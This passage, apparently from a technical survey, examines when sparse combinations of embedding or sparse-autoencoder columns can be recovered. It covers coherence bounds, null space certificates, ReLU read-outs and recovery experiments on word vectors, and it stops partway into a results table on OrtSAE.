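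**Both members.** The simple bound again stops at 7, because the cosine of 0.8 now counts towards the overlap inside $S$. But inverting the pair's own $2 \times 2$ Gram matrix exactly, and using the series only for the small cosines, gives

$$\frac{0.15 + 0.015(k-2)}{0.85 - 0.015(k-3)},$$

which is below 1 up to $k = 25$. With both similar columns already in the support, no close imitation remains outside it.

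So every support of up to 7 columns passes, which is the best possible result for orthogonal matching pursuit. At $k = 8$, the small cosines can have signs that make the bound exact. Tropp proved that if the condition fails for a support on which sparse representations are unique, orthogonal matching pursuit fails on some vector with that support.

The same accounting gives a certificate for all supports of a general matrix. Requiring $e + f < 1$ for every support of size $k$ is the same as requiring, for every pair of columns $i$ and $l$,

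$$|\langle a_i, a_l\rangle| + \big(\text{sum of the } k-1 \text{ largest values of } |\langle a_i, a_j\rangle| + |\langle a_l, a_j\rangle| \text{ over other } j\big) < 1 .$$

With 32,000 columns this takes about $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ additions and a search for the largest values, which is easily feasible. At $k = 2$ the condition requires the three absolute cosines among any three columns to add up to less than 1. A pair with an absolute cosine of 0.8 can therefore pass, but three variants of a word with an average cosine of ⅓ can't, so for trained embeddings the obstacle at $k = 2$ is now families of related tokens.

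### Relaxing the null space property

The null space property of order $k$ holds if, in every nonzero null vector, the $k$ largest entries by magnitude make up less than half of the sum of absolute values. The largest such share over all null vectors is hard to compute, but *On Verifiable Sufficient Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery via ℓ1 Minimization* (Iouditski and Nemirovski, 2008) bounds it from above by linear programming.

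Take any vector $y_i$ in the $d$-dimensional space. If $Av = 0$, then $\sum_j \langle y_i, a_j\rangle v_j = 0$, and subtracting this from $v_i$ gives

$$|v_i| \le \varepsilon_i \sum_j |v_j|, \qquad \varepsilon_i = \max\Big(|1 - \langle y_i, a_i\rangle|,\; \max_{j\ne i} |\langle y_i, a_j\rangle|\Big).$$

So $y_i$ should have an inner product near 1 with its own column and near 0 with the others. Finding the best $y_i$ is a linear program with $d$ unknowns, and its optimum equals the largest share that entry $i$ can hold. If the $k$ largest $\varepsilon_i$ add up to less than ½, basis pursuit recovers every $k$-sparse vector. The choice $y_i = a_i/(1+\mu)$ reproduces the coherence theorem, so the linear programs do at least as well.

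In the example with one close pair, let $y_1$ be a multiple of $a_1 - 0.8a_2$, which is perpendicular to $a_2$. Then $\varepsilon_1 = 0.070$, and $\varepsilon_2$ is the same by symmetry. The other columns have $\varepsilon_i = 0.0148$. The 26 largest $\varepsilon_i$ add up to 0.494, so basis pursuit recovers every 26-sparse vector. Yet this matrix has $\delta_2 = 0.8$ and fails the sharp restricted isometry condition at $k = 1$.

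A tighter version chooses all the $y_i$ together. It chooses the matrix $Y$, with columns $y_i$, to minimise the largest sum of $k$ absolute entries in any column of $I - Y^\top A$. Setting $Y = cA$ for a suitable number $c$ satisfies this test whenever $\mu_1(k-1) + \mu_1(k) < 1$, so the test also covers everything that cumulative coherence certifies. But the program has $dN$ unknowns before any reformulation, and for 32,000 columns in 4,096 dimensions its standard form has about two billion constraints. Iouditski and Nemirovski's experiments used at most 1,024 columns, and they ran the joint version only at 256. In these experiments, the programs certified substantially more active entries than coherence did.

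Multiplying $A$ on the left by an invertible matrix changes the best $y_i$ but not the optimum in either version, so a shared direction or a stretched axis can't spoil the certificate as it can spoil $\mu$ and $\delta$. If the $y_i$ all have length at most $\beta$ and the largest sum in the joint test is $\alpha < \tfrac12$, then for a $k$-sparse $x$ and noise of length at most $\varepsilon$, the total absolute error of basis pursuit is at most $4k\beta\varepsilon/(1 - 2\alpha)$. This bound grows with $\beta$, so a certificate that needs very long $y_i$ is sensitive to noise.

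The largest $k$ the method can certify is of order $\sqrt d$. To pass the test, $Y^\top A$ has to be close to the $N \times N$ identity, but its rank is at most $d$. The same conflict produces the Welch bound. Iouditski and Nemirovski prove that for $N \ge 32d$ the joint test can't certify $k \ge 2\sqrt{2d}$, which is 181 at $d = 4{,}096$. They also prove that if $\delta_m \le \tfrac14$, the test passes for $k$ up to at least about $\sqrt m$, roughly the square root of what restricted isometry would certify.

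In *Testing the Nullspace Property using Semidefinite Programming*, d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui (2008) relax the same quantity differently. The largest share is the maximum of $u^\top v$ over null vectors $v$ with absolute sum 1 and vectors $u$ whose entries have absolute values of at most 1 that sum to at most $k$. They replace all the products of entries of $u$ and $v$ with one positive semidefinite matrix and drop the rank-one requirement. Their bounds were slightly better than the linear ones in experiments, but they have the same asymptotic limit and take much more computation. For 32,000 columns, the matrix would be $64{,}000 \times 64{,}000$.

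Linear programming can also refute the null space property. Iouditski and Nemirovski fix $k$ positions and signs and, among null vectors whose absolute values sum to 1, find the one with the largest signed sum at those positions. They then move the positions and signs to that vector's $k$ largest entries in absolute value and repeat. The share of the absolute sum in the $k$ largest entries never falls. If it reaches ½, the null vector is a proof that basis pursuit fails at this $k$. The search can start from any positions and signs.

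| Test | Work for 32,000 columns, $d = 4{,}096$ | Decoders covered | Guaranteed $k$ with one pair at 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual coherence | $4 \times 10^{12}$ multiply-adds | Both | 1 |
| Cumulative coherence | The same, plus a short list per column | Both | 1 |
| Sums over pairs of columns | A further $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ additions | Both | 7 |
| Exact recovery condition, one support of 20 | $2.6 \times 10^9$ multiply-adds | Both | 7, 25 or 33, depending on the support |
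| One linear program per column | 32,000 programs with 4,096 unknowns each | Basis pursuit | 26 |

All of these tests allow entries of either sign, so they are stricter than necessary for a model whose features are never negative. In *Verifiable conditions of ℓ1-recovery for sparse signals with sign restrictions*, Juditsky (also spelled Iouditski), Kılınç Karzan and Nemirovski (2009) developed the corresponding conditions for vectors with known signs at some positions. These conditions also lead to computable certificates.

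### An exact test for a thresholded read-out

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the decoder $\mathrm{ReLU}(A^\top h + b)$, where $b$ is a fixed vector of biases. A network's next layer could plausibly apply this decoder, whereas it doesn't solve linear programs. Their features are binary, and the decoder succeeds if its output is positive at exactly the positions where the features are 1. They write $W$ for $A$ and define $k(W)$ as the largest $k$ for which one choice of $b$ works on every binary vector with at most $k$ ones.

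Unlike the null space property, this is easy to compute exactly. Feature $i$ is misread as active if the others push its inner product up too far, and the worst case is the $k$ columns with the largest positive inner products with $a_i$. It is misread as inactive if the others pull it down, and the worst case is the $k-1$ most negative ones. A bias that separates the two cases exists if and only if

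$$\big(\text{sum of the } k \text{ largest positive } \langle a_i, a_j\rangle\big) + \big(\text{sum of the } k-1 \text{ largest negative ones, in size}\big) < \|a_i\|^2 .$$

The quantity $k(W)$ is the largest $k$ for which this holds for every $i$. Computing it requires only two sorted lists per row of the Gram matrix, one for each sign. The columns don't need unit length. If active features vary in strength between $x_{\min}$ and 1, the right-hand side becomes $x_{\min}\|a_i\|^2$.

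For unit columns, the left-hand side is at most $\mu_1(k) + \mu_1(k-1)$, so the read-out works at any $k$ that passes Tropp's cumulative test. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also prove an upper limit on $k(W)$. If $k'$ is the largest $k$ with $\mu_1(k-1) < 1$, then $k(W)$ lies between $\lfloor k'/2 \rfloor$ and $k'$. In the example with one close pair, $k(W)$ is at least 7.

The condition for feature $i$ involves only row $i$, so each token gets its own guarantee, and tokens such as "Cat" and "cat" may fail without affecting the guarantees for others. At $k = 2$ only three cosines enter the sum, so a token whose cosines are all below ⅓ in absolute value passes, whichever other token in the vocabulary is active. In four of *LLaCO*'s eight models the median token's highest cosine is below ⅓, so about half of their tokens or more can be read at $k = 2$, provided there are no large negative cosines.

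Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian matrices with $N \ge d \ge 100$, $k'$ is between $\tfrac12\sqrt{d/\ln(40N^2)}$ and about $3.4\sqrt d$ with probability at least 90%. For 32,000 columns in 4,096 dimensions, this range is wide, from 6 to 215. The cumulative test already shows that such a matrix has $k(W) \ge 7$.

For real equiangular tight frames with more than $d+1$ columns, $k'$ is exactly $1/\mu$ rounded up, and $k(W)$ is half of $k'$, rounded down. The proof uses the fact that all columns but at most one have a fairly even mixture of positive and negative inner products with the others, so the largest possible positive and negative interference both occur.

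Worst cases are rare, as one of the paper's examples shows. For 50 vectors in 25 dimensions with cosines of $\pm\tfrac17$, the theorem gives $k(W) = 3$, but a single threshold of $6/7$ correctly identifies a 6-sparse vector.

The read-out can also succeed where basis pursuit fails when the features are binary. For the three vectors at 120°, all cosines are negative and $k(W) = 2$. If the first two features are active, their read-outs are each ½ and the third is −1. Basis pursuit on the same $h$ returns $(0,0,-1)$, because it doesn't use the fact that the features are binary.

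### Guarantees for most supports

Requiring success on every support limits the read-out to $k$ of order $\sqrt d$. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also consider a matrix that stays fixed while each feature is active independently with probability $p$. Their bias places the threshold halfway between the readings 0 and 1 and then corrects for the average interference. For unit columns, the decoder finds exactly the active features with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ if

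$$pN \;\le\; \mathrm{sr}(A)\left(\frac{1}{8\ln(2N/\varepsilon)} - \frac{\mu}{6}\right),$$

where $pN$ is the expected number of active features and $\mathrm{sr}(A)$ is the stable rank, here $N$ divided by the largest squared singular value. A tight frame has stable rank $d$, so if its coherence is low the number of active features can grow in proportion to $d/\log N$. Interference on a feature is a sum of independent terms, whose total variance the largest singular value limits. The coherence enters only through the size of a single term.

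At ordinary widths, the constants cancel much of the gain. With 32,000 columns in 4,096 dimensions, a coherence of 0.025 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the guarantee for a tight frame covers about 15 expected active features, fewer than the 20 that the coherence theorem covers in the worst case. With 130,000 columns in 16,384 dimensions, the guarantee for a matrix at the Welch bound would cover about 100, compared with 68 for the coherence theorem. A matrix with $\mu = 0.095$, like the random one, gets no guarantee because the bracket is negative. The raw embedding of GPT-2 small gets no useful guarantee either, because its stable rank of at most 3.7 limits the formula to less than one active feature.

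Vompa's guarantee for one fixed support puts the randomness in the columns instead, and the entries of $x$ can follow any distribution on $[-1,1]$ that doesn't depend on the columns. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the interference on one reading is large, and adding up over all $N$ readings shows that every error stays below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{(1-\alpha)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

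Here $\alpha$ is the share of the tolerance that the analyst reserves for noise, and $\delta$ is a failure probability, not a restricted isometry constant. For 32,000 columns in 4,096 dimensions, a tolerance of ½ and a 1% failure probability, the formula allows $k = 32$ without noise and $k = 20$ if a fifth of the tolerance is reserved for noise. The cumulative test, which covers every support, certified only $k = 7$ for a matrix of this kind.

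Vompa's theorem covers each support separately, with a random matrix drawn for that support, so it doesn't guarantee that one matrix works on all supports. But since the failure rate averaged over matrices and supports is at most 1%, Markov's inequality implies that at least 90% of random matrices have a failure rate of at most 10% when averaged over supports.

The exceptional supports are easy to find. For a typical column of the random matrix, the 32 columns that overlap with it most would shift its reading by about 1.7, more than three times the tolerance, if their signs lined up. A random support almost never contains such a group, but a trained network may well produce one because its related features tend to occur together. An analyst can apply Ivanitskiy and colleagues' formula to a learned matrix, but not Vompa's, because its proof needs random columns.

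### A fixed matrix times a random one

Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson's theorem on products $A = XR$ offers a way to prove restricted isometry without checking sets of columns, if the matrix has the right origin. $X$ is fixed, $R$ has independent random entries with mean 0, variance 1 and light tails, and the condition to check is

$$\mathrm{sr}(X) \ge C\,k\log(N/k),$$

where $C$ depends on the accuracy required and on the tails of the entries.

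For one $k$-sparse unit vector $u$, the entries of $Ru$ are independent with variance 1, so $\|XRu\|^2$ is on average the sum of the squared entries of $X$. The Hanson–Wright inequality, a concentration result for quadratic forms, shows that the probability of a fixed relative deviation from this average is exponentially small in the stable rank of $X$. A union bound over a fine grid of sparse vectors completes the proof, much as for ordinary random matrices. The stable rank replaces the number of rows, which makes sense because adding rows of zeros to $X$ would increase $d$ without adding information. If $X$ is the identity, the condition reduces to the usual $d \ge Ck\log(N/k)$, so its dependence on $k$ and $N$ cannot be improved in general. If only a fraction $\beta$ of the entries of $R$ are nonzero, the requirement grows by a factor of $1/\beta$.

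An analyst can compute a stable rank from the largest singular value, but that is not enough to certify a trained matrix. The theorem relies on the entries of $R$ being independent, which the stable rank cannot establish. Writing the matrix as $XR$ does not establish it either, because for any invertible $X$, any matrix with independent rows equals $XR$ for some $R$.

Trained embeddings don't seem to fit this model. Left multiplication by $X$ preserves linear relations between columns, so if $a_i$ is a weighted sum of its neighbours, column $i$ of $R$ is the same weighted sum of the corresponding columns of $R$. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* found that such weights are very similar across language models for most tokens, which we wouldn't expect if the columns were independent and random. Training also adds updates to a random initial matrix rather than multiplying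 it by a fixed matrix.

Even with a better fit, the condition on $X$ would be restrictive. When $N$ is much larger than $d$, the stable rank of $XR$ is close to that of $X$. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average cosine of 0.0161 limits the stable rank of the normalised embedding to about 62, while $k\ln(N/k)$ is already 95 at $k = 10$. Projecting out the shared direction would raise the stable rank by an amount that depends on the next-largest singular value.

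The description is more natural for a network whose first matrix stays random. Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson mention linear maps applied to random word vectors, and deep linear networks (networks without nonlinearities) with a random first layer. But if the later layers are trained on top of that layer, $X$ depends on $R$, and the theorem requires them to be independent. A union bound over all possible $X$ fails, because $X$ has about $d^2$ free entries and the failure probability is at best exponentially small in $d$. Noiseless basis pursuit avoids this problem, because an invertible $X$ doesn't change the null space.

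An analyst can test whether a matrix has this form with one matrix inversion. If $A = XR$ with $N$ much larger than $d$, then $AA^\top$ is close to $N\,XX^\top$, and the columns of $(AA^\top)^{-1/2}A$ should behave like independent random vectors. For 32,000 columns in 4,096 dimensions, their cosines should have a standard deviation of about 1/64 and a maximum near 0.1. If the columns for "cat" and "Cat" still have a large cosine afterward, the random model is wrong for at least those columns, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to the matrix.

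## Testing recovery by experiment on learned embeddings

For the eight embedding matrices that *LLaCO* measured, coherence and cumulative coherence guarantee recovery of only a single active token. An experiment can show recovery of many more, because it only has to estimate how often recovery succeeds on one kind of input. For a Gaussian matrix with 32,000 columns in 4,096 dimensions, the guarantee for every sparse vector held only up to $k = 13$, while the standard theory predicts that basis pursuit starts to fail on *typical* sparse vectors only near $k = 840$.

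### Design of a recovery test

1. Collect supports from data that the network would meet, such as the distinct tokens of real paragraphs, and draw an equal number of random supports of the same sizes.
2. Choose the coefficients (for text, the number of times each token occurs) and compute $h = Ax$. If the network's own vectors are only approximately sparse sums, add noise of a similar size.
3. Run the decoder on $h$ without giving it the support.
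4. Compare the nonzero positions in its output with the true support.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the same supports with a random matrix of the same shape, and plot success against $k$ for both matrices and both kinds of support.

The strictest score for step 4 is the share of trials in which the decoder finds the whole support and nothing else. The F1 score is less strict. It combines the share of returned tokens that are correct with the share of true tokens that the decoder returned. A decoder that returns 20 tokens for a 20-token sentence, 18 of them correct, has an F1 score of 0.9 but fails the trial under the strict score.

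Random supports drawn uniformly from a vocabulary contain mostly rare words, while documents consist mostly of common ones, so a gap between natural and random supports may come from word frequency rather than meaning. To separate the two explanations, the analyst can build a third kind of support by taking each word from a different document, which keeps the word frequencies but removes the shared topic.

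When basis pursuit returns the wrong vector, the solver may have caused the error. If the output fits $h$ and the sum of its absolute entries is no larger than that of $x$, the recovery method itself has failed. If the sum is larger, the solver stopped too early, since $x$ would have been a better answer.

If all $n$ trials succeed, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, which is 6% for 50 documents and 0.6% for 500. This bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, so a matrix that passes on 500 film reviews may still fail on a list of chemical names.

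### Sums of word vectors

Arora and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind in 2018, on static word vectors. Each word has one fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to occur near it. Adding up the vectors of a document's words gives $h = Ax$, the set-up described above, where $x$ holds the word counts. Language models have since replaced static vectors for most purposes.

The documents came from SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and IMDB, a collection of full reviews that are on average more than ten times longer. The word vectors were trained on Amazon product reviews with squared norm, a method related to GloVe. Vectors of random signs, scaled to unit length, served as the baseline. At vector widths from 50 to 1,600, the researchers ran basis pursuit on 200 documents from each dataset and averaged the F1 scores.

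The trained vectors needed about half as many dimensions as the random ones for near-perfect recovery. This is a substantial gain because the required number of dimensions depends only weakly on vocabulary size. For example, if Gaussian vectors for 20,000 words need 400 dimensions to recover a typical document, recovering it with 200-dimensional Gaussian vectors would require cutting the vocabulary to about 1,000 words.

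A second experiment fixed the width at 200 and compared 1,000 real documents with sets of randomly picked words. The trained vectors did better than random vectors on the documents but worse on the random word sets. Training seems to have improved recovery for one kind of support at the expense of others. The experiment didn't control for word frequency, so it doesn't show how much of the reversal comes from topic rather than frequency.

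The advantage doesn't depend on one training method. Arora and colleagues also tested 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors trained on web pages, news, Wikipedia or product reviews. Once scaled to unit length, these vectors matched random ones on the short SST sentences and beat them on IMDB. The scaling removes basis pursuit's bias towards longer columns, and only the squared-norm vectors did well without it.

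These results surprised the researchers because such vectors can't satisfy restricted isometry. Versions of restricted isometry or incoherence that need to hold only for most supports don't explain the results either, because they still require the columns of a typical support to be nearly perpendicular. Training pulls together the vectors of words that occur in the same document.

### The supporting hyperplane property

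Because word counts are never negative, recovery can be tested exactly for a single document. Nonnegative basis pursuit finds the vector with the smallest sum among all nonnegative vectors consistent with $h$. Khodak's master's thesis from the same project, *On the Compressed Sensing Properties of Word Embeddings* (2018), gives a full account of when the method succeeds.

Let $S$ be the support, and suppose that some vector $y$ satisfies

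$$\langle y, a_i\rangle = 1 \;\text{ for } i \in S, \qquad \langle y, a_j\rangle < 1 \;\text{ for } j \notin S .$$

The points $v$ with $\langle y, v\rangle = 1$ form a hyperplane. It contains all the active columns, and every other column lies on one side of it, together with the origin. This is the supporting hyperplane property for $S$. If $w$ is any nonnegative vector with $Aw = h$, then

$$\sum_{i \in S} x_i = \sum_{i \in S} x_i \langle y, a_i\rangle = \langle y, h\rangle = \sum_j w_j \langle y, a_j\rangle \le \sum_j w_j .$$

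The two sums are equal only if $w$ uses no column outside $S$. If the active columns are linearly independent, $w$ must then equal $x$, so $x$ is the only vector with the smallest sum. Conversely, whenever $x$ is the unique solution of nonnegative basis pursuit, linear programming duality guarantees that such a $y$ exists. Khodak proves the equivalence geometrically, using a theorem of Donoho and Tanner about the faces of the polytope whose corners are the columns and the origin.

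The condition doesn't mention the sizes of the entries of $x$, which simplifies the experiment. One exact success with every coefficient set to 1 proves recovery for every positive combination of the same words, and for every subset of them. (For ordinary basis pursuit the outcome depends on the support and the signs, but again not on the sizes.)

For example, when the columns are the three vectors in the plane at 120°, ordinary basis pursuit fails on $x = (3,1,0)$, but nonnegative basis pursuit recovers every positive mixture of the first two columns. To see this, take $S = \{1, 2\}$ and $y = (1, \sqrt3)$. The inner product of $y$ with each of the first two columns is 1, and with the third it is −2, so the property holds.

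A close pair such as "cat" and "Cat" does no harm here. If their cosine is 0.9 and only "cat" is active, $y$ can be the vector for "cat" itself, which has an inner product of 0.9 with "Cat". Analogies can do more harm. If the relation king − man + woman = queen held exactly for word vectors, "king" and "woman" would have the same sum as "queen" and "man", so no decoder could tell the two pairs apart. Any $y$ with inner product 1 with both "king" and "woman" would have inner products with "queen" and "man" that add up to 2, so they couldn't both be below 1. Real word vectors satisfy such relations only approximately, which leaves a small difference for the decoder to use.

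Once $S$ is fixed, the property's conditions are linear in $y$, so a linear program can check them. The program's unknowns are the $d$ entries of $y$ and a margin $t$. It maximises $t$, up to a cap of 1, subject to $\langle y, a_i\rangle = 1$ on the support and $\langle y, a_j\rangle \le 1 - t$ elsewhere. The property holds if the largest $t$ is positive. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096, the program for each document has about 4,100 unknowns and 32,000 constraints. The null space property is intractable to check because of the number of possible supports, about $5 \times 10^{71}$ for 20 tokens. A test on a sample of documents avoids this difficulty because it checks only the supports in the sample.

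Khodak notes that linear programs of this size are hard to solve in practice and uses a smooth substitute. This method keeps the active columns exactly on the hyperplane, measures how far each other column falls short of a fixed margin, and minimises the sum of the cubes of these shortfalls. The minimum is zero exactly when the property holds.

A quick first attempt is to take $y = A_S(A_S^\top A_S)^{-1}\mathbf 1$, the shortest vector that has an inner product of 1 with every active column. One multiplication by $A^\top$, about $1.3 \times 10^8$ multiply-adds at this size, is then enough to check whether all other inner products are below 1. Each $\langle y, a_j\rangle$ is the sum of the coefficients in the best approximation of $a_j$ by active columns. Tropp's exact recovery condition bounds the sum of their absolute values, so any support that meets his condition also passes this test.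 A failed test is inconclusive, because another $y$ may work.

Khodak and his co-authors checked the property on 500 documents from each dataset, and the trained vectors satisfied it more often than random vectors did. They suggest this is because training places words that occur together close to one another and far from the rest of the vocabulary, which makes it easier to fit a hyperplane between the two groups.

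Khodak doesn't claim that this is a full explanation. If it were, the words in a document would be the ones closest to the sum of their vectors, but he found that they often aren't. Some have a small or even negative inner product with the sum, yet basis pursuit recovers them. A theory of why trained vectors work so well has to account for these words, and Khodak leaves that open.

### Related words and unrelated words

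Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li (2018) ran an independent test with a different decoder in *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors*. They solved the LASSO over the whole range of its penalty, kept as many of the highest-weighted words as there were dimensions, and solved the resulting system of linear equations exactly. If the true words are among those kept, this returns their exact weights. From a sum of 300-dimensional vectors over a dictionary of 100,000 words, the method recovered 36 words. The LASSO with one fixed penalty recovered 5, and picking the sum's nearest neighbours recovered 2.

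The result depends heavily on the decoder. An analyst who tried only nearest neighbours would have concluded that the sum holds almost no information.

They also compared their measurements with the theory for Gaussian vectors. The table gives the theory's predictions for a dictionary of 10,000 words, with a rough formula that reproduces the second column when $N$ is much larger than $d$.

| Width $d$ | Words recoverable from most sums | Words recoverable from every sum | $d / (2\ln(N/d))$ |
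| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 11 | 3 | 11 |
| 300 | 41 | 11 | 43 |
| 600 | 97 | 25 | 107 |

The measurements for randomly chosen words fitted the second column fairly well. With the largest dictionary, 538,116 words, the decoder could recover around 20 randomly chosen words, matching the formula at 300 dimensions. These vectors therefore behaved much like Gaussian ones on unrelated words. In the Arora experiment, by contrast, trained vectors did worse than random ones on random words, but the two experiments used different vectors, widths and decoders. With a 100,000-word dictionary and 300 dimensions, the decoder recovered 36 words, while the formula gives 26. The final exact solve may explain the difference, since it still works with extra candidates.

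Related words were much easier to recover. The researchers picked one word, collected its nearest neighbours and summed a random half of them. They recovered more than 90 related words, compared with about 20 unrelated words at the same width and dictionary size. Judging by cosines alone, this should be the hardest case, because every word in the sum has equally similar words outside it.

A likely reason follows from the hyperplane argument. With 90 active words and 90 left out, the neighbourhood has about 180 columns, fewer than the 300 or 600 dimensions of the larger embeddings tested, so the problem is not underdetermined within the cluster. These columns are almost certainly linearly independent, so $y$ can have an inner product of 1 with each active word and a smaller one with each word left out. The other half a million words lie further from the cluster's shared direction, which makes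 it easier to keep their inner products with $y$ below 1 too.

The third test is weaker evidence. Mousavi, Rezaee and Ayanzadeh (2019), in *A Survey on Compressive Sensing*, compared GloVe vectors with random sign vectors on two datasets of single sentences, with vocabularies of 17,000 and 20,000 words and embedding widths from 50 to 1,600. They counted a trial as successful if the relative error was below $10^{-7}$, and reported that both ℓ1 and greedy methods recovered the sentences efficiently. But they used only 50 documents, and single sentences have few words, so the test provides little evidence about where recovery fails.

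### Where greedy decoders fail

In their 2018 experiments, Arora and colleagues found that orthogonal matching pursuit did poorly on sums of trained vectors, while ℓ1 methods did well. A nonnegative variant, which discards negative coefficients at each step, recovered documents from squared-norm vectors almost as often as basis pursuit but did badly with GloVe. The two training methods have similar objectives, so even matrices trained in similar ways may need separate tests.

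An example from Summers-Stay and colleagues suggests how greedy recovery can fail. They recovered all 90 entries of Wikipedia's list of fruits from a single 600-dimensional sum. The dictionary word closest to that sum was "fruit", which isn't on the list. A greedy decoder would pick "fruit" first, and orthogonal matching pursuit never removes a column it has picked. If the algorithm continues until it has found all the true columns, the refit gives "fruit" a weight of zero, provided the chosen columns are linearly independent. A fair test should therefore allow more than $k$ steps. Mousavi and colleagues quote a theorem that bounds the algorithm's error after $30k$ steps, but it requires restricted isometry, which these vectors lack.

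However, greedy decoding did best on a language model's activations. Vompa trained autoencoders with different encoders on a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, allowing 32 active features, and measured how much the model's loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. The loss rose by 0.041 with matching pursuit, a greedy method that subtracts one feature at a time. It rose by 0.100 with an ordinary one-step encoder and by 0.132 with an encoder that corrects all its estimates together over 16 rounds. All three explained 99.9% of the variance, so comparing only reconstruction error would have shown no difference.

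The two findings are consistent if recovery depends as much on the coefficients as on the matrix. Most words occur once in a document, so the nonzero entries of $x$ are nearly equal and the sum of the word vectors points towards the topic. A language model's activations have coefficients that fall off steeply, which suits a greedy method. A recovery test with all coefficients equal to 1 would therefore underestimate how well greedy decoders work on activations, and one with steeply falling coefficients would overestimate how well they work on text.

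### Tests on transformers

Searches of the preprint literature found no such test on a transformer's embedding matrix. The closest use of sparse decoding they found is in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025), which moves a model to another model's vocabulary. For each token the first model lacks, the method approximates the other model's embedding as a sparse sum of its embeddings of tokens both models share, then uses the result to build a vector for the missing token. There is no true support to compare with, so a good approximation shows that some sparse sum lies close to the embedding, but not that the decoder found the right one.

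A proper test would be easy to run on a first-layer attention head. The head averages token vectors with weights that are never negative, so the hyperplane property applies directly to the embedding multiplied by the head's matrix. The supports would be the tokens that the head attends to on real text. For GPT-2 small, which has 64-dimensional heads and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, Gaussian columns would typically allow recovery of about 5 tokens. If the learned matrix allowed recovery of many more on real text and fewer on shuffled text, the 2018 result would carry over to transformers.

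Recovery is harder to test on activations from the middle of a network because nobody knows the true features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests it indirectly. It learns a dictionary from the activations, computes a sparse code for each text by solving an ℓ1 problem, and trains a simple classifier on the codes for eight tasks, such as identifying the language or the topic. On Gemma-2-2B the classifier averaged 95.8% accuracy, against 94.6% for codes from a sparse autoencoder and 95.6% for the raw activations. On the much smaller Pythia-70M the three figures were 92.4%, 92.2% and 92.2%.

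These differences are too small to be much evidence about recovery. Raw activations do almost as well without decoding, so the tasks don't depend on finding the correct support, and a dictionary with the wrong columns could score just as high.

### Unfamiliar combinations and the network's own read-out

Natural supports are right for estimating how a matrix performs in ordinary use, but safety questions often concern unusual inputs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests combinations of features that are missing from the training data. With three features, the training data contain the first with the second and the second with the third, and the test data pair the first with the third. On synthetic data with up to 500 features, ℓ1 decoding with a learned dictionary led to 92% accuracy on the held-out combinations, compared with 83% for a linear classifier on the raw activations. With the true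 dictionary, accuracy was about 97% at every size up to 10,000 features.

The last figure is encouraging for the decoder, but it is not evidence about trained matrices. The matrix in that experiment does not depend on which features occur together, so a new combination is no harder to recover than a familiar one. In a word embedding, the geometry comes from co-occurrence, and a new combination resembles the random word sets on which trained vectors did worse. Analysts who care about unusual inputs should hold out pairs of tokens that rarely occur together and report the success rate on those pairs separately.

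Recovery by basis pursuit also doesn't show that the network itself extracts individual words, and it may not need to do so to perform its task. Arora and colleagues found that a linear classifier on 1,600-dimensional sums of GloVe vectors classified the sentiment of IMDB reviews with 89.2% accuracy, slightly better than one given the full word counts (88.3%). Khodak notes that the theory that would explain such results depends on restricted isometry, so successful recovery doesn't explain them.

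*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* studies a read-out that a network could compute, made of one linear map, a bias and a ReLU. Its autoencoders use this read-out to reconstruct compressed lists of the words present in stretches of Wikipedia text, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Natural supports, here the sets of words that occur together in real text, again helped recovery. The reconstruction of "Beatles" was close to worthless when that word was the only one in the input, but in real text it explained more than half the variance. The other words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained the word.

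The gain comes from interference that strengthens correct readings. The band members' surnames have directions that overlap with that of "Beatles", so their presence raises its reading. When similar words appear without "Beatles", the bias and the ReLU suppress the false reading. A good score on natural text may therefore depend partly on which words occur together. To measure this effect, an analyst can remove one word from a real support, leave the others in place, and count how often the decoder still outputs the removed word.

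## Coherence of sparse autoencoder dictionaries and training to lower it

Researchers can only estimate the coherence of the features in a model's middle layers, usually from the decoder matrix of a sparse autoencoder. The matrix's columns depend on the model and on the autoencoder's size, random initialization and training objective, which rewards overlapping columns.

Suppose a model stores "red" and "square" along perpendicular unit vectors $r$ and $s$. An autoencoder with columns $r$ and $s$ needs two active features to represent a red square. Adding the column $(r+s)/\sqrt2$ reduces this to one, which the sparsity objective rewards. The new column has a cosine of 0.71 with both $r$ and $s$, so the dictionary's coherence is at least 0.71, although the model's own features have a coherence of zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, call this feature composition. They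 also describe feature absorption, in which a column for words that start with E stays inactive on "elephant" because the column for that token already includes the starts-with-E direction, so those two columns also overlap.

A larger dictionary can hold more such columns. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second autoencoder on the decoder columns of a first, and found that the columns often break down into combinations of features from a smaller autoencoder. Near-copies seem rarer than such combinations. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found almost no near-copies in dictionaries of 8,192 features for Pythia-70M.

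### Overlap with and without a penalty

Korznikov and colleagues tried to remove this overlap by adding a penalty to the autoencoder's loss. At each training step they split the features at random into chunks and compute

$$\frac1N \sum_i \Big(\max_{j \ne i} \cos(a_i, a_j)\Big)^2,$$

where the maximum runs over the other features in the same chunk as $i$. With 65,536 features in eight chunks, a feature meets its nearest neighbour about once every eight steps. The base method is BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations in each batch, here 70 per token on average.

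The table gives their results for layer 20 of two models. The overlap is each column's cosine with its nearest neighbour, averaged over all columns. Matryoshka autoencoders use nested dictionaries, in which a small set of general features must reconstruct the activation reasonably well on its own.

| Autoencoder | Overlap, Gemma 2 2B | Explained variance | Overlap, Llama 3 8B | Explained variance |
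| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
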